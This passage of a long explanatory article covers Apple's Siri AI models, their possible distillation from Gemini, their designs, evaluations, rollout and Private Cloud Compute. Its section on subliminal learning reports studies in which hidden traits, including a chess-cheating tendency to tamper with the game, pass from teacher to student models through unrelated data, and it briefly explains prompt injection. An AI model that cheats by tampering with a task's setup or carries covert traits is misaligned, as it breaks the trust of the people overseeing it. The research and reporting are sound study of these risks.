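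Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with random ones in which each number appeared about as often as it had in the teacher's replies. In Pythia, these sequences still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference. A teacher with a preference for cats apparently uses some numbers slightly more often, and a related student can learn the preference from that alone. In OLMo, however, the random sequences passed on only 5% to 36%, and when earlier researchers shuffled the numbers from larger chat models, most of the effect disappeared.

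Researchers have disputed whether any of this applies outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. When they trained all the weights, the preference did not pass. Feng and colleagues got the same result at first, with 3% of answers naming the cat after full training, compared with 87% for the smallest LoRA. But with far more data the effect appeared in full training too, and Tang and colleagues also observed it there, so it is not an artifact of LoRA. The result with more data is more relevant to a company like Apple, which can use far more data than an academic group.

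Their finding that the preference can depend heavily on the context in which the student learned it has held up better. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. One test could therefore miss a trait that another would reveal.

### From animals to abilities

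A preference for owls would do little harm in Siri AI, but Dubiński and colleagues tested whether more consequential traits can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In every test, the student started from the same model as its teacher.

The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, which it did correctly 95.2% of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers removed anything to do with spelling or counting letters. A student model trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on the counting test. In another experiment, the teacher had a strong tendency to cheat at computer chess by tampering with the game. A student trained on number sequences the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model.

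The form of distillation can greatly affect how much a student model learns from its teacher. In one study's hardest test, the student had to predict the outputs of a small random neural network that only the teacher had been trained on. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the correct answers when it learned from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, compared with none when it learned from the text alone. The student trained on text alone did learn the right answer format.

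Training on a teacher's probabilities may also make a shared origin less important. In Tang and colleagues' on-policy experiments, students picked up the teacher's favourite animal about as readily from unrelated models as from their own. This is largely because a teacher that favours bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability everywhere, even when the text mentions no animals, and the student has access to those probabilities. When the researchers hid the animal names, the effect shrank sharply, and between two Pythia models of different sizes it almost disappeared.

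Ordinary prose can also carry preferences between unrelated models. In a variant that Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher model that likes, for example, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and the researchers remove every answer that seems to refer to the country. Feng and colleagues report that the preference can still reach a student from another model family. Later researchers found that such answers contain faint traces of the preference, which readers can often spot. Apple's training was probably closer to this than to the number experiments, since an assistant needs to learn from useful answers.

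### Why the origin of Apple's foundation matters

Nobody outside the two companies has tested whether Apple's models have picked up hidden traits from Gemini. The experiments indicate what is possible and under which conditions, but they differ from what Apple did. In most of them, researchers planted one exaggerated trait and tested for it straight after training, whereas Apple trained its models on much else besides Gemini's outputs.

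If Apple trained its foundation from scratch, its models contain none of Google's weights. They would have learned whatever is visible in Gemini's outputs, and filtering could remove much of what Apple didn't want. Hidden traits would be a minor concern if Apple used only Gemini's text, and a somewhat larger one if it used Gemini's probabilities.

If the foundation came from Google, Apple's models would contain weights that began as Google's, however much later training had changed them. That would be much closer to what most people mean by a Gemini model being built in. Hidden traits could also pass more easily, but only if the teacher had started from the same weights. Models from the same company don't necessarily share starting weights, and a Gemini frontier model and a 3-billion-parameter model for phones may well not. In the tests with Pythia models of different sizes, the students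 that beat every control gained a median of only 1.9 points.

Apple says that all five models share the same foundation, so the origin of that foundation matters for the small model on the phone as well as for the largest one in the cloud, whose relation to Gemini is the most disputed.

It also affects how easily Apple could do without Google. In *Siri AI*, Nachez calls a dependency in training "temporary and reversible", because Apple can choose another teacher for its next generation of models. This is right for distillation, although the current models would keep what they learned from Gemini. But if the starting weights are Google's, changing teachers would not remove them, and Apple would have to repeat the pre-training to produce its own base model.

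## The five Apple models behind Siri AI

Apple derived five models from that shared foundation. It has published a good deal about the design of some, but almost nothing about AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the one that runs in Google's data centres.

| Model | Number of weights | Main tasks | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion, all active | Everyday text and image tasks | The user's device |
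| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, 1 to 4 billion active | Siri's new voices, dictation and other requests on the device | Apple's most capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Unpublished | Most server requests | Apple chips, under Private Cloud Compute |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Unpublished | Creating and editing images | Apple chips, under Private Cloud Compute |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Unpublished | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools | Nvidia chips in Google Cloud, under Private Cloud Compute |

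AFM 3 Core is a dense model, meaning it uses all its weights to produce every word. Its 2025 predecessor handled tasks such as summarising and rewriting text. Apple compressed that model to 2 bits per weight, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*. At that rate, 3 billion weights take up about 0.75 GB, so a phone can hold the whole model in memory.

AFM 3 Core Advanced has nearly seven times as many weights. It accepts text, images and speech, and responds in text or speech. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* (2026) reported that it runs on phones with 12 GB of memory. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the iPhone Air, the Pro versions of the iPhone 17, and Macs. Some other devices that support Apple Intelligence have only the smaller model.

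### How Core Advanced fits on a phone

A computer normally keeps all of a model's weights in working memory (DRAM), because it has to read them again for each word it generates. A phone has little working memory, and the operating system and apps need most of it. The phone has far more flash storage, where it keeps apps and photos, but flash is much slower to read.

The memory the model needs depends on how many bits the phone uses to store each weight. At 4 bits, or half a byte, 20 billion weights take up 10 GB, most of the memory in a 12 GB phone. The 1 to 4 billion weights active at any one time need only 0.5 to 2 GB.

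| Bits per weight | All 20 billion | 1 billion active | 4 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (uncompressed) | 40 GB | 2 GB | 8 GB |
| 4 (assumed) | 10 GB | 0.5 GB | 2 GB |
| 2 (close to Simon's measurement) | 5 GB | 0.25 GB | 1 GB |

Apple has not published the real figure, but Simon found that the weights on his Mac occupy a 4.95 GB file, or about 2 bits per weight. Two bits can represent only four values. For its 2025 on-device model, Apple used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scaling factor. Compression and the other optimisations lowered that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 67.8% to 64.4%.

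Even 5 GB of memory is a lot for a phone to set aside all day for an assistant. Core Advanced therefore keeps all its weights in flash storage and copies into memory only those it needs for the current request.

The weights that Core Advanced can leave in flash are mostly in its feed-forward blocks. A language model of this kind is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. The attention part combines information from different words in the text, and the feed-forward block then processes the numbers for each word separately. The feed-forward blocks contain the vast majority of the model's weights, which Apple divided into groups called experts. Shared experts are always active and stay in memory, while routed experts stay in flash until they are needed for a request.

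Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which normally selects new experts for every token (a word or piece of a word). This works well when all the experts are already in memory, but flash is too slow for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the experts selected for one token take up 0.5 GB and the phone reads 2 GB per second from flash. Loading them would take a quarter of a second, so if every token needed different experts, a 100-token answer would involve 25 seconds of loading.

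Core Advanced selects its experts for the prompt as a whole. A small, dense part of the model makes the selection while processing the user's request, and the phone then generates many tokens with the same experts. In the example, the wait drops to a quarter of a second. The best experts for the start of a long answer may not suit the end, so the model repeats the selection, which Simon observed about every 32 tokens. At that rate, the 100-token answer would need four selections and at most one second of loading, or less if some experts stayed the same.

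Apple also sets the number of active weights in advance for each feature. It tested the new voices and dictation with 1 billion active. If a harder task follows, the phone can add weights to those already in memory instead of loading a different model.

Simon's measurements broadly confirm Apple's description. About 636 MiB of weights stayed loaded on the Neural Engine, the part of Apple's chips designed for AI, and the Mac read other weights from flash storage as needed. (A MiB is about 5% larger than a megabyte.) Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and its safety models together used 2.0 GiB of memory. A comparable open model that kept all its weights in memory used about 15 GiB. Simon tested on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, so the figures for a phone could differ.

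### Instruction-following pruning

Apple researchers had been working on this problem for years. In 2023, a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights needed more than 14 GB of memory, too much for most phones. *LLM in a flash* (2023) proposed storing the model in flash and loading only the weights needed at each step, but this method still loaded weights for each token.

The method that Apple credits for Core Advanced comes from *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Pruning means removing the less useful weights from a model to make it smaller and faster. Developers usually do this once, and every user gets the same reduced model. Hou and colleagues instead trained a small second model, the predictor, to select which weights to keep for each prompt.

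They pruned only the feed-forward blocks. A simplified block performs this calculation:

F(X) = σ(XW₁)W₂

X contains the numbers that represent the words, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and σ is a simple function applied to each intermediate result. The pruned version adds a mask m, a list of numbers that in the simplest case are all 0 or 1:

F(X, m) = (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂

The symbol ⊙ means that each intermediate result is multiplied by the matching number in the mask. Suppose there are four intermediate results and room to keep two. The predictor uses the prompt to give them scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The first and third score highest, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0). The second and fourth results are now zero whatever the input, so the computer can leave out the second and fourth columns of W₁ and the matching rows of W₂, which make up half of the block's weights. The remaining weights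 form an ordinary dense block of half the size.

The predictor in these experiments had about 300 million weights. Hou and colleagues started with a language model they had already trained, then trained it further together with the predictor. They first used ordinary text split into chunks. The predictor took one chunk as input and selected the weights the language model would use to predict the next. The researchers then trained both models on several million examples of instructions and good responses.

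They compared a model that used 3 billion of its 9 billion weights for each prompt with two dense models:

| Test | Dense, 3 billion | 9 billion, 3 billion active | Dense, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3% | 42.0% | 44.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 31.8% | 36.7% | 37.3% |
| MMLU | 61.8% | 65.5% | 67.8% |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 27.3% | 31.3% | 38.6% |
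| WinoGrande (common sense) | 69.8% | 67.0% | 74.3% |
| Time to first token | 0.36 s | 0.47 s | 0.85 s |

On coding and mathematics, the pruned model came close to the 9-billion-weight dense model and started answering almost twice as fast. It beat the small dense model on most tests, even though that model had trained on 9 trillion tokens, compared with 5 trillion for the larger one. The benefit was smaller for open-ended instructions, which are more like what people ask an assistant. On WinoGrande, the pruned model did worse than the small dense model.

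Planning the use of software tools also matters for an assistant. On this task, the pruned model scored 45.4%, against 25.2% for the small dense model. But the pruned model's score dropped to 37.5% when Hou and colleagues started with a model of 12 billion weights, so some of the gain may be luck.

In the first layer, the predictor chose much the same weights for every prompt, but in later layers its choice depended on the subject. Prompts about mathematics and physics shared many weights there that prompts about history or law did not use. The researchers also tried choosing the weights once for a whole task, from a short description of it. The average coding score fell from 42.0% to 40.6%, and the MATH score hardly changed. This is encouraging for phones, where one feature may do the same kind of work many times a day.

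Core Advanced goes beyond this experiment. It has 20 billion weights instead of 6 to 12 billion, it loads whole experts where the researchers chose individual rows and columns, and it can change its selection in the middle of an answer. Hou and colleagues also measured speed on server-type chips (GPUs), so their results do not show how well a phone performs when loading weights from flash. Simon's memory measurements are more useful for that.

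### The server models

AFM 3 Cloud handles requests that are too demanding for the device. It uses a design that Apple introduced with its 2025 server model and calls a parallel-track mixture of experts.

The design reduces the time that chips spend waiting for each other. A large model can be too slow on one chip, so operators divide the work among several. In the usual arrangement, each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips must combine their results twice per layer, once after attention and once after the feed-forward block. A 48-layer model needs 96 of these exchanges for each token.

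In *Parallel Track Transformers*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead divided the model into several narrower models, called tracks, that run side by side. The tracks exchange results only after every D layers, which reduces the number of exchanges in a model with L layers from 2L to L/D. With 48 layers and D = 8, that means 6 exchanges instead of 96.

Every token passes through every track but uses only some of the experts inside the tracks. In Apple's 2025 server model, every second layer had experts.

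Fewer exchanges can make a model less accurate, mainly when it is small. Wang and colleagues found that setting D = 8 lowered a 6-billion-weight model's MMLU score from 56.0% to 36.0%, but a 30-billion-weight model's only from 63.0% to 61.5%. The larger model produced its first token 15% to 30% sooner in most of their tests. Its total text output per second rose by up to 32%, though it fell in some tests with long answers. They ran these tests on Nvidia chips, so the gains may differ on the Apple chips behind AFM 3 Cloud.

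Apple reports that the new version has "several key upgrades" that make training more stable and help the model find and use information in long texts. It has not said what the upgrades are or how many tracks or weights the model has.

ADM 3 Cloud creates and edits images, including Genmoji, Apple's custom emoji. It can produce images in different shapes and resolutions, and uses other Apple Foundation Models to guide its work. Adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights, specialise it for particular tools, such as Spatial Reframing in the Photos app. Apple names no earlier research as the basis for the model's design.

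Apple has published even less about AFM 3 Cloud Pro. It describes what the model is for and which chips it runs on, but not its design. Jason Cross took this model to be essentially Google's own.

### What comes from Apple's own research

The published research is the best evidence that these models are really Apple's own. Apple researchers submitted the pruning paper in January 2025, a year before Apple and Google announced their collaboration, and Apple described the parallel-track design later in 2025. MacStories guessed from the January date that Apple had been developing Core Advanced for some time and then improved it with Gemini's outputs.

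Core Advanced and AFM 3 Cloud are unlikely to be finished Google products that Apple relabeled. Both have unusual designs that Apple had already published, and Apple had already used the design of AFM 3 Cloud, the server model. The case that AFM 3 Core is Apple's own is weaker but still reasonable, since Apple presents it as the next version of its own 3-billion-weight model.

However, a model's design doesn't show where its weights came from. Instruction-following pruning starts with an already trained model. Hou and colleagues used one from Apple, but the method would in principle work on one from Google.

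Apple also changed its tokenizer. Its 2025 models had a vocabulary of about 150,000 entries, far smaller than the one Core Advanced shares with Gemma 3. So Apple can't have made Core Advanced simply by continuing to train last year's model. It had to at least replace the weights tied to the old vocabulary.

In 2025 Apple also had its own teacher model. It trained a larger mixture-of-experts version of the on-device model and used it to improve the small one during the last tenth of the small model's initial training. So Apple already knew how to distil a model before it had access to Gemini's outputs, and it presumably gained a much better teacher from Google.

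### Apple's evaluations

Apple's published results come from its own human graders. They judged whether responses followed instructions, were truthful and were well presented. For questions about pictures, they also judged whether the model had understood the image. In side-by-side tests, the graders compared how a new model and its 2025 predecessor responded to the same prompt.

| Test | Preferred the new model | Preferred the 2025 model | Neither | New model's share when graders had a preference |
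|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |

The last two columns are calculated from Apple's percentages, assuming the remaining prompts were ties. Apple left ties out of its image result for AFM 3 Core, a preference of more than 61%. The comparable text figure is therefore 66%, not 45.6%, so the small model improved by similar amounts on text and images.

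The server model improved much more. Apple also had graders score each of the model's responses without comparing it to another response. Overall satisfaction was about 36% higher than for the 2025 model, and the score for following instructions was 21% higher.

Apple published only scores of this second kind for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Satisfaction was about 10% higher than for AFM 3 Cloud on text and 14% higher on images, and the model did 14% better on mathematics. These are relative improvements, so if AFM 3 Cloud had satisfied graders 70% of the time, a 10% improvement would mean 77%, not 80%. Apple left out the starting values, so readers can't work out either model's actual scores from these percentages.

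Apple also did not give the number of prompts or graders, or any margin of error. When it studied a sample of its preference data in 2025, it found that graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of it. A lead as large as the server model's is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of a few points could be.

All these tests compare Apple's models only with other Apple models, so they do not show whether AFM 3 is as good as Gemini, or how much of the improvement came from Gemini's outputs and how much from more training or better designs. The server model's predecessor was also fairly weak. It scored 80.2% on MMLU, compared with 85.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was already a year old. Apple published that comparison in 2025, along with results for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, but in June 2026 it did not compare its new models with any competitor's. No published figures support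 Subramanya's remark that AFM 3 Cloud Pro matches Gemini frontier models in quality.

### Tests by outsiders

As of early December 2026, Apple does not seem to have published the promised technical report, which was to include new benchmark results. No one seems to have published independent benchmark results for AFM 3 Cloud or AFM 3 Cloud Pro either, even though Siri AI has been available since September.

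Simon's tests of Core Advanced are the main exception. He gave it and three open models the same 20 mathematics problems on his Mac. Core Advanced came last, but used about a third as much energy as the best open version he ran. Twenty problems are too few for a precise ranking, and Apple advises app developers not to use the on-device model for basic mathematics, code or logical reasoning. The test is therefore a poor measure of how well the model does the jobs Apple built it for, such as summarising a message or reading a reply aloud. The result does suggest that Core Advanced is much weaker than a frontier model, despite anything it learned from one.

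### Safety measures

Apple starts with a taxonomy, a list of sensitive subjects that its models should treat with care. The 2025 version had 6 categories and 58 subcategories, including hate speech, controversial topics and stereotypes. Apple updates the list as it identifies new risks.

Apple then trains the models to respond appropriately in different languages. Separate guardrail models, also adapted to individual languages, check for harmful material. People also deliberately try to provoke harmful responses, which is known as red teaming, and native speakers help refine these attempts. In 2025 Apple described an additional list of terms for urgent cases. For example, a slur in a prompt could trigger a warning in the writing tools or stop the system from making a Genmoji.

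Simon observed some of these protections on his Mac. Two models, each with 300 million weights, run separately from Core Advanced. Judging by their names, one classifies text and the other checks images. He also found a reference in the system log to a list of forbidden output tokens. The two safety models take up 0.7 GiB of the 2.0 GiB of memory he measured, a large share on a device where Apple has worked so hard to save space. Because they are separate, Apple can update them without changing the main model, and they would work the same way if that model came from Google.

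Apple claims "significant progress" on safety for the new models but has published no figures to support it. A particular risk for Siri AI is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a message or web page in the hope that an AI model will follow them. Apple named this risk in 2025, when its assistant could do much less. Siri AI reads people's messages and emails and can act in their apps, so a successful attack could do more damage. Apple's June article about the models doesn't mention prompt injection.

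## The new Siri voice and the release of Siri AI

Core Advanced also produces Siri AI's new voice. People with a compatible iPhone could try the voice during the summer in test versions of iOS 27, before Apple released Siri AI in September.

On 12 August, the British technology site T3 reported in *Siri's new voice is now available to try on your iPhone* that the third public beta of iOS 27 had enabled a voice setting that was greyed out in earlier betas. It said users could choose between two base voices and adjust how fast and how expressively Siri spoke.

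The setting did work that week, but it was not new. Apple releases betas to app developers first and to the public later, and numbers the two series separately. Mendes had reported in early July, in *iOS 27 beta 3 lets users fine-tune how Siri sounds*, that the controls were greyed out in the first two developer betas and active in the third. The first public beta, released on 13 July, was identical to that third developer beta, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Now Available to Public Beta Testers* (2026). The public had therefore been able to change the voice for about four weeks when T3 wrote about it. T3 probably confused the third public beta with the third developer beta. It also listed a mobile signal indicator in Control Centre as a feature of the release, though Apple had just removed the indicator from the developer version.

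Developer beta 5, released on 10 August, extended the controls to all seven American and all four British voices, as MacRumors' *Everything New in iOS 27 Beta 5* (2026) reported. The third public beta came out the next day and probably included the extra voices, but MacRumors' *Third iOS 27 and iPadOS 27 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) did not say which developer beta it matched.

Each of the two controls has five levels, so every voice has 25 possible combinations. Siri speaks continuously while the user moves a slider, and its voice changes with the setting. The choice also applies to Apple Maps and Safari.

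Joining the beta was free and required no developer account. Users signed up on Apple's beta website with the Apple Account they used on their phone, accepted the terms, and then chose the iOS 27 public beta under Settings > General > Software Update. The voice controls were under Settings > Siri > Voice. 9to5Mac told readers to back up their phones first, because a beta can have bugs and drain the battery. Techlicious, whose reviewer had used the software on an iPhone 17 Pro, recommended that most people wait for the finished version.

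### Devices

In August, the only iPhones that supported the voice setting were the iPhone 17 Pro, iPhone 17 Pro Max and iPhone Air. The phone generates the speech itself, so it must be able to run Core Advanced. T3 listed the A19 Pro chip as the requirement, while MacRumors' *New iOS 27 Beta 3 Feature is Limited to These iPhone Models* (2026) listed 12 GB of memory. All three phones have both, so the list of supported iPhones doesn't show which of the two is required.

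Apple's rules for iPads and Macs suggest that both the chip and the amount of memory matter. An iPad with an M4 chip and 8 GB of memory doesn't qualify, and neither does a Mac with an M2 chip and 24 GB.

Siri AI itself runs on many more devices, because it does not depend on Core Advanced. Apple published both lists in June:

| Product | Siri AI | New expressive voices |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, iPhone 16 models or later | iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max |
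| iPad | iPad mini (A17 Pro), models with M1 or later | M4 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | M1 or later | M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 10 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby | None listed |

Someone with an iPhone 16 could therefore use Siri AI in the beta but not the new voice. Even people with a supported phone did not get Siri AI immediately after installing the beta, because Apple had a waitlist, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Public Beta Reportedly Available This Week* (2026).

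### Apple's listening test

Apple tested the new voice by asking people to rate speech from Core Advanced and from the text-to-speech system it was already using. In this kind of test, listeners rate short recordings from 1 to 5, where 1 usually means bad and 5 means excellent. The average of all the ratings is called the mean opinion score, so ratings of 5, 4, 4, 3 and 5 would give a score of 4.2.

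| Type of speech | Existing system | Core Advanced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 3.87 | 4.15 | 0.28 |
| Conversational | 3.82 | 4.24 | 0.42 |

An increase of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 of every 100 ratings going up by one point while the others stay the same. Apple wrote that customers would clearly notice a difference of just 0.1. The improvement was larger for casual language, such as a text message that Siri reads aloud. The existing system did slightly worse on this kind of text than on speech in general, while Core Advanced did better. Apple published two pairs of recordings for comparison, one of a group chat about a book club and one of walking directions. Apple tested both the voice and dictation with Core Advanced at its smallest setting, 1 billion active parameters.

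A mean opinion score combines everything a listener may like or dislike about a voice, including its rhythm, its clarity and how human it sounds, so it doesn't show which of these improved. As with its other evaluations, Apple gave no sample size or margin of error. People rate a recording partly by comparison with the others they have just heard, so Apple's 4.15 isn't comparable with a score from another company's test. The result is good evidence that listeners preferred the new voice to Apple's old one, but it doesn't show how Siri sounds next to the Gemini assistant or ChatGPT.

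### Dictation

Core Advanced also turns speech into text for dictation. In Apple's side-by-side comparison, graders preferred the new system's text in 44.7% of cases and the old system's in 17.6%. If the remaining 37.7% were ties, the new system won about 72% of the comparisons in which graders had a preference.

Those figures are for overall quality. Graders also judged punctuation, capitalization, layout, style, how well the text captured the speaker's meaning, and how the system handled disfluencies, such as "um" and restarted sentences. They preferred the new system on all six.

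Apple describes this in its press release as a major improvement in accuracy. That may be right, but the published test doesn't measure accuracy directly. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A system could win Apple's comparison mainly by punctuating better and removing hesitations, while getting about as many words wrong as before.

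### What the voice reveals about Google's role

The voice is a good test of the August report because it clearly separates training from inference. The phone turns the answer into sound without contacting Apple's or Google's servers, but Core Advanced is one of the four models that Apple refined using Gemini's outputs. TechCentral.ie's description of Google's role fits this case well.

It fits only the voice, though, since the words Siri speaks can come from somewhere else. If someone asks a difficult question, a model on a server may write the answer. The phone then reads it aloud in the same voice it uses for a text message, so the user can't tell from the sound where the answer came from.

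Apple also has not described the voice training in enough detail to show how much Gemini contributed to the speech itself, and it has not said whether the Gemini outputs it used included audio. The outputs may have been text that made Core Advanced better at understanding and writing language, while the voices came from recordings of actors. So there is no basis for saying that the new Siri voice derives from one of Google's voices.

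### The release and the languages

Apple released Siri AI on 14 September with iOS 27 and its other new operating systems, at first only in English. Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* reported the plan to add these languages a few days before the release, and Apple added all five on 26 October with iOS 27.2. The same update let Siri AI recall earlier conversations, so a user can ask again about a restaurant it recommended.

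*Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages* (Blake, 2026) reports that traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese are due by the end of the year. Of the 16 languages Apple Intelligence supports, six have no announced date for Siri AI: Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Swedish and simplified Chinese. The first five are spoken mostly in the European Union, and simplified Chinese is used mostly in mainland China. Apple has not been able to release Siri AI on iPhones in either place, so it may well see little point in finishing these languages first, although it hasn't given that as the reason.

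The new voice may be available in fewer languages than Siri AI. Apple listed the customisation feature only for English in its June preview of iOS 27.

Siri AI is not available to children under 13. Apple also sets daily limits on features that depend on its server models, and the limits vary with how difficult the requests are and how busy the system is. Apple plans to charge for higher limits, and 9to5Mac reported that most paid iCloud+ storage plans will include them. The limits should not affect the voice, which does not use Apple's servers.

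### The European Union and China

In the EU, Siri AI is available on the Mac and Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. The reason is the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms, known as gatekeepers, to let competing services work with theirs. These rules apply to Apple's iPhone and iPad systems but not to its Mac and Vision Pro systems. The Apple Watch is excluded because it needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI, as 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) explained.

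Apple and the European Commission blame each other for the delay. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the company spent months proposing ways to release Siri AI while safely supporting other virtual assistants, and that regulators accepted none of them. The Commission says Apple failed to propose an adequate plan for making Siri AI work with competitors' products, according to Techopedia's *European Union Delays Make Siri AI Ground Zero*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, and Apple CEO Tim Cook held talks around the beginning of July that Reuters reported as "constructive", but the talks had not led to a release by early November.

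The dispute is about access for other companies' assistants. Neither side has said it concerns Google's part in the models, and Mac users in the EU already use the same models.

In China, Apple has begun with its older AI features. On 4 November it opened some of them, including live translation, writing tools and photo editing, to Chinese developers in a beta of iOS 27.3, with a full release planned for December. *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reported that the update does not contain Siri AI or the other new AI features Apple presented in June.

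For Chinese users, Apple has a different outside partner, the Chinese company Alibaba. Siri can pass some requests to Alibaba's Qwen model, which can also answer questions about photos and documents and write original text. This resembles the ChatGPT extension more than the arrangement with Google.

### Reviews

Most reviewers liked Siri AI. Federico Viticci of MacStories used the beta for a month before the first public version came out. In *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, he called it "a much better Siri", predicted that it would probably be a massive success, and thought its chatbot abilities would be a serious threat to OpenAI. Ryan Christoffel of 9to5Mac, also after a month, wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that it did all the main things he had wanted.

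The praise continued after the release. In *If you don't like using Siri*, Espósito (2026) told Engadget's readers that Siri now understood them better. A reviewer for PhoneArena found that it could accurately answer nearly every question, but took a little longer than the old Siri to set an alarm or timer. The delay is minor compared with the large improvement, though setting timers has always been one of Siri's most common uses.

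The technology journalist David Pogue came closest to a systematic test by trying 125 requests. Most of them appear to have worked, judging by the title of Christoffel (2026), *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*. However, Pogue chose the requests himself and did not put the same ones to a competing assistant under controlled conditions.

In *iOS 27 beta 3/4*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the owner of an iPhone 15 Pro reported that Siri AI had never activated during the beta. On 15 September, with the release version installed, the phone had set aside 6.78 GB for Apple Intelligence, twice as much as before, but Siri AI still did not start. It is unclear from one report how common the problem was.

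These reviews date from September or earlier, before Apple added the October languages and the ability to recall conversations. They are also of limited use for judging Google's contribution, because they compare Siri AI mainly with the old Siri, a weak standard.

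## Running Siri requests on Google's servers

Siri sends its hardest requests to AFM 3 Cloud Pro, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Apple wrote in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on 8 June 2026, that it was extending Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to third-party data centres for the first time.

Apple's earlier Private Cloud Compute sites already included space in buildings run by other companies. An Ernst & Young audit report names three of these companies, Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which handle physical security. The servers there used Apple's own chips, but in Google Cloud the machines also belong to another company.

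Apple still runs AFM 3 Cloud and the image model on its own chips. The headline of Richmond (2026), in *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud*, therefore overstates the change when it describes Apple as "ditching private infrastructure". InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* rightly calls it an expansion and not a migration.

### Ownership, control and access

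Google owns and operates the machines. Its staff can switch them off, replace parts and decide who enters the building.

Apple says that it keeps complete control over PCC software, which handles users' requests, and that its devices will trust only software it has cryptographically approved. The PCC software runs on top of a host system, which starts each server and divides it into virtual machines that behave like separate computers. Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies engineered this host software together and made it open source. The chips also contain firmware from their makers. The jointly built platform is consistent with Federighi's denial that Apple uses the infrastructure that serves Google's own customers.

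With most cloud services, whoever owns the machine or controls the software can also read the data. Encryption in transit doesn't prevent this, because the server must decrypt a request before a model can work on it. PCC is meant to make requests readable only inside a sealed-off part of the server, and only while the model is working on them, with no way in for Apple or Google. NVIDIA claims that with its technology nobody can look at users' chats, "not even the system's builders". How far Apple has achieved this goal depends on the details of the design.

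### The five requirements

Apple introduced PCC in 2024, in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, and says that its five core requirements are exactly the same on Google's servers.

- Stateless computation: the server uses a request only to answer it, and keeps nothing afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology has to enforce the protections. A company rule against reading requests would not be enough, since an employee could break it and the company could change it.
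- No privileged runtime access: nobody has a special way into a running server, including an engineer who is trying to fix an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't single out one person's requests, and would have to attack the system as a whole.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

Apple's own servers change their disk encryption keys every time they restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable. Before accepting user data, they also enter a mode that blocks debugging and administrative commands. Apple says the Google servers follow "many of the same" security patterns but has not listed them all.

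Even with "stateless" processing, a server can retain something from one question to the next. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded an expansion of Apple's PCC security guide on 7 July. The new contents list, which ConductAtlas also published, includes an agent for longer conversations that keeps "bounded cross-request state" over a lasting connection. An assistant needs this to answer follow-up questions, but it means that Apple promises to delete data when the processing ends, which may be after several requests.

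The same list includes speech synthesis on PCC. Apple can evidently generate speech on servers as well as on the phone, though the list doesn't show which features or devices use server-based synthesis.

### How a request reaches the model

Apple has not published a full account of how requests reach Google's servers. The steps below combine Apple's June post with the PCC protocol described in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), which covers the system before the expansion.

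1. The phone collects anonymous tokens. It identifies itself to an Apple service, which confirms that the device may use PCC and issues a long-lived token. The phone later exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens, each meant for a single request.

2. The phone checks the server. When a PCC server starts, its hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software, a number that changes if anyone alters the software at all. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key. This signed statement is an attestation. The phone checks the signature and looks for the fingerprints in a public log of PCC releases. If they aren't there, the phone does not send the request.

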